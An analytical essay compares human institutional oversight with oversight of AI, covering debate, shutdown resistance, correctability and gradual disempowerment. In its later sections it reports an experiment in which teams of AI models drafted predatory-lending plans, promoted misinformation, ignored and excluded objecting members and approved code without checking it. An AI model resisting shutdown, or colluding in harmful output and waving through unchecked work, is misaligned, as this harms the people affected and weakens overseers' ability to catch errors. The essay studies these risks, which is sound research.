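Anyone appointed to keep a regulator from being captured also needs watching. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz said that this question, from the Roman poet Juvenal, suggests an endless series of guardians, which no society has.

Hurwicz thought there were several ways to end the series of guardians. He thought a few people, whom he called "intervenors", are honest and have enough power or standing to discourage misconduct by others. Voters can also act as the top level of guardians by removing officials who tolerate corruption. Even self-interest can be enough. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Unelected higher judicial officials broke up the scheme with a sting operation that advanced their careers.

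Hurwicz's neatest solution is to have the guards watch each other in a circle. Guard 1 protects the treasure and watches guard 3, who watches guard 2, who watches guard 1. Three guards are therefore enough to leave nobody unwatched. Hurwicz added the condition that watching people must actually make them honest.

A calculation shows why this condition matters. Suppose each guard can gain 10 by stealing, an honest watcher catches a thief half the time, and a caught thief loses 30. The expected penalty is then 15, so no guard gains by stealing while the others are honest, and the circle is stable. But if all three are corrupt and ignore one another's thefts, none expects a penalty, so corruption is stable too. Corruption can also spread. If guard 2 stops watching, guard 1 can steal safely and may stop watching guard 3, who then has no reason to keep watching guard 2.

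A circle of institutions that oversee one another can preserve existing honesty but cannot create it. Hurwicz noted that a normally law-abiding person may see no advantage in obeying the law when everyone else breaks it. A circle of regulators, courts and newspapers is safer if its members have different employers and different reasons to do their jobs, because one bribe or threat is then less likely to affect them all.

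### Checking an AI system that can do more than its overseer

Scalable oversight is the search for ways weaker overseers can check stronger AI systems. It matters most for work that people cannot judge directly, such as a program too long for anyone to read. This difficulty largely disappears when a simple program can check the result. For example, a proof checker can verify each step of a formal mathematical proof no matter how capable the system that wrote it is, although people still have to make sure the theorem is the one they wanted proved.

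For other tasks, one idea is to divide the work into pieces small enough for a person to check. Another is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, as rival lobby groups do in Lupia and McCubbins's account.

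Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate helped AI judges that lacked information the debaters had, but gave mixed results when the judge saw the same material and was less capable. A legislature's usual difficulty is that officials know more than it does, so its methods are a better guide to handling missing information than lesser ability.

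Overseers of institutions and of AI systems also have different means of investigation:

| | Institution | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | Overseers can read files, audit accounts and question staff under oath. | Developers can read a model's outputs and examine its internal calculations, but they understand these only in part. |
| **Repeat** | Nobody can rerun a past decision with one fact changed. | Developers can give a model the same task thousands of times and vary one detail. |
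| **Copy** | A government can copy another country's rules, but not its staff or their habits. | Developers can make exact copies cheaply. |
| **Test** | Inspectors can use drills and undercover visits, which are slow and expensive. | Developers can test a model in many invented situations before releasing it, but it may behave differently in real ones. |

Developers can therefore run experiments on an AI system that no auditor could run on a ministry. But exact copies of a system share the same faults, so copies checking one another may all miss the same error. Reviewers within teams of AI models do sometimes fail. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most capable AI systems are becoming harder to oversee.

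### When the original goal fades or disappears

An overseer who finds no rule-breaking may still find that the institution has drifted from its purpose. Sociologists call this goal displacement. In 1940 Robert Merton described how it happens to individual officials. A bureaucracy trains them to follow rules reliably because this usually serves its purpose. They come to value the rules for their own sake and keep applying them even when doing so defeats that purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who had flown over the South Pole with an American expedition. The US authorities refused him citizenship because his time in Antarctica had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence.

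Philip Selznick showed in 1949 how an organisation's need for allies can have a similar effect. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal body that built dams and promoted development in the American South, won local support by letting established farm organisations and agricultural colleges run its farming programme. These allies then used their position to favour better-off farmers and to weaken the Authority's plans to keep land around its reservoirs in public ownership. The Authority became more secure, but it gave up part of its mission.

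The best-known case of an organisation outliving its goal is the US National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. According to PBS's *Polio Crusade*, by 1954 it was collecting nearly half of all donations to American health charities, although polio was a smaller threat to public health than tuberculosis or cancer. It funded research on the Salk vaccine, which was shown to work in 1955. The foundation then had many volunteers and an excellent way to raise money, but its original task was nearly complete.

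The sociologist David Sills studied these volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957). Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes a question the foundation eventually faced: what happens to volunteers' energy once they have done the job? Sills's book came out before the answer was known. *March of Dimes begins* (Vigue, 2022) recounts that the foundation turned to birth defects and premature births in 1958. Eleanor Roosevelt supported the change in a January 1960 newspaper column, reproduced in the Eleanor Roosevelt Papers, and pointed out that people disabled by polio would still need care for a long time. The foundation officially became the March of Dimes in 1979.

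This is a milder case than Selznick's, because the foundation did not neglect polio to protect itself, and donors who disliked the new cause could stop giving. Sociologists often call this goal succession, because the organisation openly adopts a new goal after achieving its old one. But the foundation could have closed and left its donors to choose other charities. Its search for a new disease suggests that some of the people running it valued the organisation for more than its fight against polio.

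### Whether organisations resist closure

Many AI safety researchers expect a sufficiently capable AI system to resist shutdown even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it continues to exist, keeps the goal it has and acquires more resources. Bostrom called this idea instrumental convergence. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.

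The polio foundation only partly fits this theory, which predicts that an agent will protect its goal and try to survive in order to achieve it. The foundation did try to survive, but it changed its goal to do so. An agent that cared only about ending polio would have had little reason to carry on after polio was gone. The foundation's survival is easier to explain by what its members wanted, which may have included their jobs, their friendships and a chance to do more good.

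Public organisations close more often than scholars long assumed. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman encouraged the view that they almost never close when he found in 1976 that only 15% of the US federal organisations that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. His sample consisted largely of old, central parts of government. Later researchers who followed organisations from their creation found many more closures. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers international organisations, and *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) covers US agencies. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) covers the US agencies set up in the first years of Roosevelt's New Deal.

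| Organisations | Number created | Number that had ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| International organisations, founded 1815–2005 | 561 | 218 (by 2015) | 39% |
| US federal agencies, created 1946–1997 | 426 | 251 (by the end of 1997) | 59% |
| New Deal organisations, created 1933–1936 | 63 | 47 (by 2007) | 75% |

Lewis's article gives the share as 62%, but its own counts work out at 59%. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the researchers followed the groups for different lengths of time. Still, government bodies do not seem unusually durable. Glor (2013) reviewed studies of organisational mortality and found that death rates were on average higher in the US federal government than among private companies.

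Many of these deaths were only partial. Of the 218 international organisations, successors replaced 61 and another 40 merged with or joined other organisations. Member states formally dissolved 58, and 48 fell into disuse. The International Refugee Organization closed in 1952, for example, but the new UN refugee agency continued much of its work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a new board to carry out the commission's remaining functions.

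International organisations that have died lasted 23 years on average. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that deaths were most common during the world wars and other upheavals, and that organisations with many members lasted longer. Her 2020 paper, *What kills international organisations?*, found that security organisations were more than twice as likely to die as technical ones. The largest organisations are harder to close. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major ones that have died since 1815.

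The age at which American agencies are most at risk of closure is harder to predict. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians close an agency only after learning how it performs, which takes time. They reject the old view that an agency becomes steadily safer as it ages. Their model also predicts that closures are least likely when the government has a large deficit, because closing an agency costs money.

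These figures show that governments can and do close organisations, but they don't measure how hard the organisations resisted. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate* (2012) compares four American agencies that Congress tried to abolish. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, while the Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment did not. The paper attributes part of the difference to each agency's network of supporters. On this account, much of the resistance comes from people outside the agency who benefit from its work.

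Staff often have less reason to resist their agency's closure than one might expect. *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability* (Libgober 2020) used 200 million US government employment records to see what happened to staff when Congress closed agencies partly because special interests had captured them. Most kept working for the government at much the same pay. Some gained, as in 1974, when Congress replaced the heavily criticised Commodity Exchange Authority with a more powerful commission and moved the staff there.

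This weakens the comparison with AI. When an agency closes, an official can move to another job with the same salary and beliefs. An AI system with a goal of its own would have no such alternative unless it expected its successor to pursue the same goal. The survival data give no strong reason to expect AI systems to accept shutdown, because the people inside an organisation usually have much less to lose from its closure than the organisation does.

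Closure does not reliably remove the worst-performing organisations either. David Lewis found that agencies were at greater risk of closure when their political opponents came to power. In Britain between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, and agencies that missed their targets were at no greater risk. By contrast, Democrats created the New Deal organisations, and a Democratic president and Congress closed 83% of those that ended.

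### Rules that make correction easier or harder

Founders can decide in advance how easily others can change or close what they create. A sunset clause, for example, makes a law or organisation expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. An organisation's supporters must then win a vote to keep it, whereas normally its opponents would have to win a vote to close it.

The New Deal organisations give some idea of how much such choices matter. Arjen Boin, Sanneke Kuipers and Marco Steenbergen calculated how long organisations with different features had lasted by 2007:

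| Feature | Average life with it (years) | Average life without it (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | 21.6 | 29.8 |
| Created by executive or departmental order | 8.5 | 31.3 |
| Created by law | 36.9 | 22.8 |
| Outside the hierarchy of existing organisations | 35.9 | 22.8 |

Only 11 of the 63 organisations had a sunset clause and only eight began by executive or departmental order, so the averages are rough. Founders may also have chosen weaker protections for bodies they expected to be temporary. But the pattern makes sense, because a president can cancel an order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law. Sunset clauses matter much less in international affairs, where only four of the 218 defunct organisations ended because their founding treaties expired.

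Amendment rules set out how people may change an institution's basic terms. Entrenchment means making those terms harder to change than ordinary rules. To amend the US Constitution, for instance, supporters normally need two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Germany's constitution bars amendments to a few principles, including human dignity.

Entrenchment makes an institution harder to misuse, but also harder to correct. In an assembly of 100 members that can change its rules by simple majority, 51 members can make a change and 50 can block one. If the rule requires two-thirds, 67 members can make a change and 34 can block one. Each extra vote needed to hijack the institution therefore means that one fewer vote is needed to block a justified correction.

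Hungary shows both dangers. In 2010 an alliance led by the Fidesz party won about 53% of the vote and slightly more than two-thirds of the seats, which was enough to change the constitution. The alliance passed a new one without opposition support. It then put matters such as family policy into laws that only another two-thirds majority could change. A constitution that was fairly easy to amend thus let one alliance make its own policies hard to correct.

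Sunset clauses carry the same risk, as the history of the US Renegotiation Board shows. Congress set up the board in 1951 to recover excess profits from defence contractors, and required it to seek regular reauthorisation. By the early 1970s it had a huge backlog and was examining large contractors only superficially. Reformers exposed these failings, and the board later began to recover noticeably more money. But defence lobbyists campaigned against it, its authorisation lapsed in 1976, and Congress let its funding run out in 1979.

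Brian Libgober thinks it plausible that the industry tolerated the board while it was weak and moved against it once it showed signs of becoming effective. Opponents in Congress argued instead that the board was no longer necessary because thousands of auditors already checked contracts in advance. Either way, the sunset clause meant that the contractors' allies could get rid of the board by blocking its renewal, without having to pass a law.

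Delay can make hijacking harder without giving a minority a permanent veto. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution by simple majority, but it must normally vote twice, with a general election in between. A party that wins power briefly cannot rewrite the rules before voters have a chance to vote it out, but urgent corrections are delayed too.

Designers of AI systems face a similar choice. A system that accepts correction from whoever controls it will also obey someone who has stolen that control. Developers could reduce the danger by letting many people stop the system but requiring several to agree before anyone changes its goals. This would work well if switching the system off does little harm, but less well if the system guards a power grid or monitors other AI systems, because an attacker might only want to switch it off.

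## How far human members keep institutions in check, and what changes when AI does their work

Every method of overseeing an institution depends on the cooperation of people inside it. An auditor needs clerks to hand over the accounts, and a government that closes an agency needs the agency's staff to stop work. These people can also disobey a harmful order or tell a journalist about it. Some AI researchers conclude that companies and states are a poor guide to advanced AI, because a very capable AI system would have no human members to restrain it. Others worry that institutions will become harder to keep in check as AI systems take over their members' work.

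### Why a company is a poor model of a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, considered whether corporations already fit this description. He concluded that they greatly outperform individuals only at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player. When the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against thousands of people who chose their moves together over the internet, he won.

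Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, similarly argues that a company can ask everyone for ideas and choose the best, but that the gains from asking more people soon shrink. Suppose ideas average 100 points for quality, with a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten independent ideas will score about 115 on average, the best of a hundred about 125, and the best of a thousand about 132. Real companies will do worse, because colleagues tend to think alike and managers may not recognise the best idea.

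Size doesn't make a company quick to react either. An insurer with enough staff can process thousands of claims at once, but it can't make any one decision faster than the people who have to make it. This limit gives governments time to respond to what companies do.

Yudkowsky also thought that a company's human members limit what it will do. Even the people in a tobacco company might balk at a plan to turn everyone, themselves included, into paperclips. The law can also punish managers personally. A company might gain from having a rival's chief executive murdered, but the people who arranged it would risk prison and receive only part of the benefit.

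An AI system whose goal was to make paperclips would have no human members to keep it in check. It might also improve its own algorithms, think much faster than people and add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. Yudkowsky therefore rejected two common arguments that compare companies with AI. One is that a superintelligence would be safe because the world has survived large companies. The other is that AI is a distraction from the real danger because companies do harm.

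These differences concern what a system can do and what restrains it. They don't much change the specification problem, since a badly chosen target can lead both a hospital and an AI system to do the wrong thing. But they are a good reason not to predict that advanced AI will be about as controllable as companies have been.

### What it takes for members to refuse

The people in an institution can refuse orders, leak documents, strike or resign, but these powers restrain some institutions much more than others. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army went in under other commanders, and Xu went to prison. At the American bank Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle the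 resulting investigations.

A single refusal achieves little if the institution can find someone else to do the job, but a single leak can achieve much more. Suppose each person who knows about a fraud has a 2% chance of exposing it, and they all decide independently. The chance that somebody exposes it is 18% if ten people know and 87% if a hundred do. A company that replaced ninety of those hundred people with AI systems that never leak would cut its risk of exposure from 87% to 18%. The true difference may be smaller, because colleagues often share fears and loyalties.

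AI systems can refuse too, and developers train them to turn down some harmful requests. But copies of one model have the same training, so they will often refuse or comply together. Whoever controls the training may be able to change how all of them respond, whereas a general who wants obedient soldiers has to persuade or frighten many people separately.

### The argument from the Federal Reserve

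A comment on an AI alignment forum makes a more favourable comparison, using the US Federal Reserve as its example. Congress has told this central bank to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and it broadly does so within the law. If an AI system with the same abilities and powers behaved as acceptably, people would probably say that alignment was solved. On this view, it is fair to compare a powerful institution only with an AI system that could do everything the institution can, because current AI systems have much less power.

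This is a sensible standard. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates too slowly before American inflation passed 9% in 2022, but no one lost control of it, and it then changed course.

However, the argument gives no reason to expect that an AI replacement would meet the standard. The bank's officials live in the society they serve, pay its prices and could go to prison for breaking its laws. Congress can rewrite their instructions, and they would very probably follow the new ones. If these facts explain most of the bank's good behaviour, that behaviour is weak evidence of what a system with none of these ties would do if given the same two goals.

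The forum argument is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's. Institutions may be better aligned than their critics admit, possibly because of something that advanced AI lacks.

### How a state could stop needing its citizens

If people keep institutions tolerable, replacing those people with AI could change the institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people's labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to take part.

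AI could remove that need even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys its instructions. For the state, the argument runs as follows:

1. **The state depends on its people.** It needs workers to tax, officials to run its offices, and soldiers and police to keep order. This gives rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs enough people who are willing to staff the security forces.
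2. **Governments have reasons to replace people with AI.** AI systems may be cheaper and faster than officials, and they do not take bribes or build up a personal following. A government that holds back may also fall behind its rivals.
3. **Tax revenue shifts from wages to AI.** The government then loses less money if its citizens are badly educated or out of work.
4. **The security forces need fewer people.** Soldiers and police can refuse to act against the population they come from. Automated surveillance and weapons weaken this check, and may let a government stop protests before they grow.
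5. **The law becomes harder for people to use.** If AI systems draft and interpret most laws, citizens may need AI to understand them. There are also fewer officials who can make an exception when a rule produces an absurd result.
6. **Formal rights lose their effect.** Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI for advice and for carrying out decisions, and ignoring the voters costs the state little.

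An example shows how the third step changes a government's incentives. Suppose a school programme costs $50 million and raises wages enough to bring in an extra $70 million in tax. A finance minister who cares only about revenue will pay for it. If AI cuts the effect on wages to a tenth, the programme brings in only $7 million. The minister will then cancel it, although the children benefit from school as much as before in every other way.

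Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may live comfortably and even enjoy better public services, but have less and less influence over what happens. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to protect their basic freedoms or meet their basic needs.

### Evidence from oil states and automated debts

The best comparison for the third step is the "rentier state", a country whose government is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments become less responsive because they don't need their citizens' taxes and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But oil also pays for a substantial part of government spending in Norway, which was already an established democracy when companies found oil there in 1969. This suggests that existing institutions can protect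 citizens after the state gains a new source of income, at least while the state still needs people for other things.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts the comparison and recommends taxing AI soon, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax could fund payments to replace lost wages, but it would also make the government's income depend on AI, which is the danger described in the original argument. People who live on payments from the state have less power over it than people whose taxes it needs, so solving the economic problem may create a political one. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden".

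Automation has already weakened one kind of check on officials. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes an automated Australian system that claimed debts from welfare recipients. Its figures were presumed correct, so recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money. The paper argues that an office run by hand would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner. This is plausible but hard to test. Human officials were not a reliable safeguard either. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the scheme's method did not fit the law, and it began anyway.

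Institutions can depend heavily on people and still treat them terribly. Plantation owners in the American South needed the labour of enslaved people and used violence to get it. Being needed protects people mainly when they are free to withhold what they provide. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states and economies have produced abhorrent outcomes. They claim only that systems that relied on people eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, and that AI could remove this limit.

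### Why one system might not correct another

When AI takes over human work, it affects the economy, the state and the media together, so we may not be able to rely on a healthy state to rein in the economy, or on voters with money and free media to rein in the state. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, people without other income will have less money to spend, and companies will have less reason to make what those people want.

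On culture, Kulveit and colleagues note that an ideology needs living followers, so one that destroys the communities that believe in it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas without human help, more harmful ideologies could survive.

Influence also passes from one system to another. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes. Companies that gain from AI could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that make it easier to replace still more people. But the same connections can also work in people's favour, as they did when governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising. The paper shows that good outcomes are not guaranteed, but it does not measure whether the harmful or the helpful influence is stronger.

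### Whether everyone would lose power, or only most people

The economic step may not follow automatically. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which automation reduces workers' share of income to about 40%. If the economy creates enough new tasks for people, the share recovers to about 60%, though total output is somewhat lower. This recovery requires tasks that people can still do competitively. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such tasks will remain, because AI may be able to do the new ones too.

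The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if wages disappeared, income would go to the people who own capital, and their AI systems could invest it for them. Governments could also tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Most people might lose their influence, but the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep theirs. If AI were well aligned, they could ask it whether their plans would lead them to lose control. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

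Defenders of the original argument reply that people can keep formal power after losing real power. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but he does not decide how to spend them. A government's AI systems might similarly serve the government as an organisation, leaving its nominal leaders to approve whatever the systems propose.

The royal example is weaker than it looks, because English kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. A closer historical match for the argument would be an elite that gave up power through many small decisions that each seemed to be in its interest.

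Competition might produce such decisions. Suppose two companies are rivals and only the stronger will survive. One tells its AI systems to make it as strong as possible, and the other gives the same instruction but requires that people stay in charge. If that requirement weakens the second of two otherwise equal companies at all, the first wins, and its people may no longer control it. The conclusion changes if keeping people in charge weakens a company very little, or if the rivals can agree to do it. Davidson thinks an agreement is realistic because there would be only a few leading companies and states, and they could use AI to help them coordinate.

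Davidson's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that everyone would be disempowered than against the claim that most people would be. He finds it convincing that power could become concentrated gradually, and he distinguishes this from a coup because nobody has to seize power illegally. Citizens outside the small group at the top might not be much better off than if everyone had been disempowered.

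He also objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. People can be selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might look after their interests better than they do. This is a fair point about outcomes, but someone who wants citizens to be able to change their minds, or to correct a system that has misunderstood them, will still want citizens to keep some power.

### Whether people would notice and resist

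Davidson thinks a slow process is less urgent than a sudden AI takeover, because society would have time to study it as it developed and could use AI to help. But people may lose the means to respond before they agree that they should. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo describes a chain in which institutions delegate more to AI because people are inefficient, people's own abilities then decline, and resistance becomes steadily harder. For example, a ministry whose last experienced tax officials retired ten years ago could not easily take tax assessment back from AI, even if Parliament ordered it to.

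Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse and leave out strikes, political movements and open conflict, all of which have accompanied earlier technological change. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Jedlička expects people who depend on the AI industry for a living to clash with those who lose out from it. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths, which makes a "global and permanent" loss of influence less likely.

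This is a gap in the argument, but some examples support resistance better than others. The machine-breakers had little lasting success, but the writers won limits on the use of AI while studios still needed them to write scripts. Strikes are therefore most likely to work early, before employers can do without the strikers.

People may also keep their jobs while losing influence, which would give them less reason to strike. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want without anyone losing a job, so employment figures would be a poor warning sign.

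Another criticism, from the Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, is that the framework assumes institutions are aligned enough today for people to correct them. Kulveit and colleagues say only that these systems are "fairly aligned". Their warning about losing influence still makes sense if people have less of it than the paper supposes, as long as they have some. But a remedy that relies on voters or regulators will fail wherever they are already powerless.

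In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit concedes that the slow process matters most in futures where people do not suddenly lose control of AI first, but he adds that it also makes coups more likely. No existing state has replaced most of its officials, soldiers and taxpayers with AI, so nobody can yet observe the complete sequence.

### An experiment with organisations made of AI

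Researchers can, however, build a small organisation entirely from AI systems and see how it behaves. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using language models already trained to behave ethically. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They compared teams of AI models with a single copy of the same model on 12 tasks that each set a business goal against an ethical one.

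In ten of the tasks, a client asked an imaginary consultancy for a business plan. The researchers based each task on conduct that a different US federal agency had punished, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. In the team version, copies of the model worked as managers, specialists and interns, and emailed one another until a communications director wrote the proposal. The single model received a list of the same roles and had to imagine a discussion among them before writing its own proposal.

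The other two tasks were for a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among programmers who had to approve one another's code:

- **News recommendations.** The program had to pick 50 articles that would attract as many views as possible. The researchers gave false articles more views on average, so a program could gain readers by spreading misinformation.
- **Sepsis treatment.** The program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so a program could save money by missing cases.

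The researchers graded the software by running it on new data and counting views, false articles, costs and missed cases. For the consultancy, AI models from several companies scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on its value to the client, including how specific and innovative it was, and on its ethics. The ethics criteria came from the constitution that Anthropic publishes to describe how Claude should behave.

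### What the teams did differently

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single models on business goals but worse on ethics. On the ten consultancy tasks, their ethics scores were 2.92 points lower on average. Part of this gap arose because single models refused more often, and a refusal earned a nearly perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points.

Human raters also scored the teams' proposals lower on ethics, at an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single models' proposals. They judged 74 proposals without knowing whether a team or a single model had written them, and considered what would happen if a company carried each one out. These figures are rough, because only one person rated each proposal and the raters were not experts in ethics. But they make it unlikely that the AI graders had simply rewarded cautious wording.

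In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from its loans, and its most profitable customers included poor households that often refinanced or paid late fees. The single model declined to target them and suggested products that would improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding customers in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and offering them loans that they would refinance every 18 months. It also recommended keeping records to defend the plan against regulators. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single model scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

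The researchers read the teams' messages and identified two mechanisms. The first was that dividing the work narrowed what each member thought about. A member assigned to search the web or project revenue did so without asking whether the whole plan was acceptable, while a single model given the entire request almost always considered the ethics.

In one example, a team member wrote in the documentation that the news program would reduce misinformation, but a different member had written the code that ranked the articles, and it moved suspected misinformation up the list. False articles made up 88% of the team's recommendations. The single model's program subtracted points for suspected misinformation, and 20% of its recommendations were false, still far above the 5% limit in the instructions.

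In the second mechanism, members who noticed a problem failed to change the outcome. In the consultancy, some members raised ethical objections by email, but colleagues ignored the objections and then stopped including those members in the conversation. In the software team, one programmer had developed a fairly balanced ranking method but approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation. Reviewers often ran the existing tests and signed off a colleague's work without comparing it with their own.

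Human organisations fail in similar ways. The airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied also had departments that each handled part of a decision. In the teams, copies of Claude Opus 4.1 ignored one another's emails. This counts against one of Yudkowsky's contrasts between companies and AI, at least for models like these, because he expected a superintelligence to cooperate perfectly with its copies.

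### Whether aligned members make an aligned organisation

In many of the consultancy tasks, the client was more or less asking for something harmful, so a proposal that served the client better was likely to score worse on ethics. The teams' lower ethics scores therefore show that they resolved this conflict differently, not that teamwork made the models malicious. The experiment cannot show what teams would do when serving the client well and behaving ethically require the same thing.

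The choice of model also mattered a great deal. The researchers repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single copies of the same model, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
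| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

The ethics gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings, but the teams also lost most of their business advantage. In the news task, the newer model behaved better both alone and in a team, but the gap between the two stayed the same. Some Opus 4.5 teams still wrote very unethical proposals for two of the consultancy clients, a car plant and an election campaign.

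The results differed for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on Claude's ethical criteria whether it worked alone or in a team. When Shen and colleagues graded the GPT models by OpenAI's published rules, they found a gap between teams and single models in only some scenarios. GPT-5-mini often did worse in a team because it could not format the emails correctly. The effect therefore does not hold for all groups of AI models.

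The ethics scores depended more on the share of members instructed to ignore ethics than on how the team was organised. Across 90 versions of the consultancy, the researchers varied its size, its hierarchy and who could email whom, and none of this made much difference to the scores. Simply adding reviewers did not close the gap either.

A smaller simulation suggests that access to information can make a difference. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes five AI models that ran different departments of an imaginary repair company after a customer's service failed. Each summarised the cause in a way that suited its own role, and later members relied on these summaries. As a result, the company's records wrongly showed that the clock for compensating the customer had stopped. All five models had seen the decisive evidence by then but did not correct the error. A single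 model given the same case did not make this mistake.

The author had to try several designs before the problem appeared. It did not appear when every member could read the same lasting document, when the raw evidence was visible early, or when members were told to revise outdated explanations. Searching this way exaggerates how common the failure is, but the designs that did not produce it suggest what might prevent it.

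Formal work on composite agents has shown that a group can pursue a goal that none of its members has. These experiments also show that individually well-trained members can produce a worse result together than one of them would alone, and that better training sometimes fixes this. A developer who has tested one model thoroughly therefore still has to test the team, as does a ministry that replaces its clerks with AI systems. Even if each system, working alone, would refuse to send an unlawful debt notice, one may calculate the debt and another may write the letter without either checking whether the law allows it.

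## AI companies and government AI institutes as test cases

OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems, each have a written duty to humanity and gave people whom investors did not choose the power to enforce it. This makes them useful for comparing two accounts of what an organisation is. If a company is an agent with a goal, that goal, whether the written duty or profit, should predict what the company does. On the coalition view, it is more useful to ask who can withhold something the others need, such as skilled work, money or legal permission.

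A few cases chosen after the fact cannot settle which account is better. People remember these cases because they were dramatic, and anyone who knows the outcome can usually make either account fit. A few predictions were published in advance, and these deserve more weight.

### The week OpenAI dismissed its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In its charter, OpenAI states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to help that project.

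When donations could not pay for its research, OpenAI created for-profit subsidiaries and sold shares in them. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole group and owed its duties to the mission. Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they put in. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Law Review chapter (2025), points out that this limit was loose. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, so a cap of 100 times would not have limited its profits until they reached $1.3 trillion.

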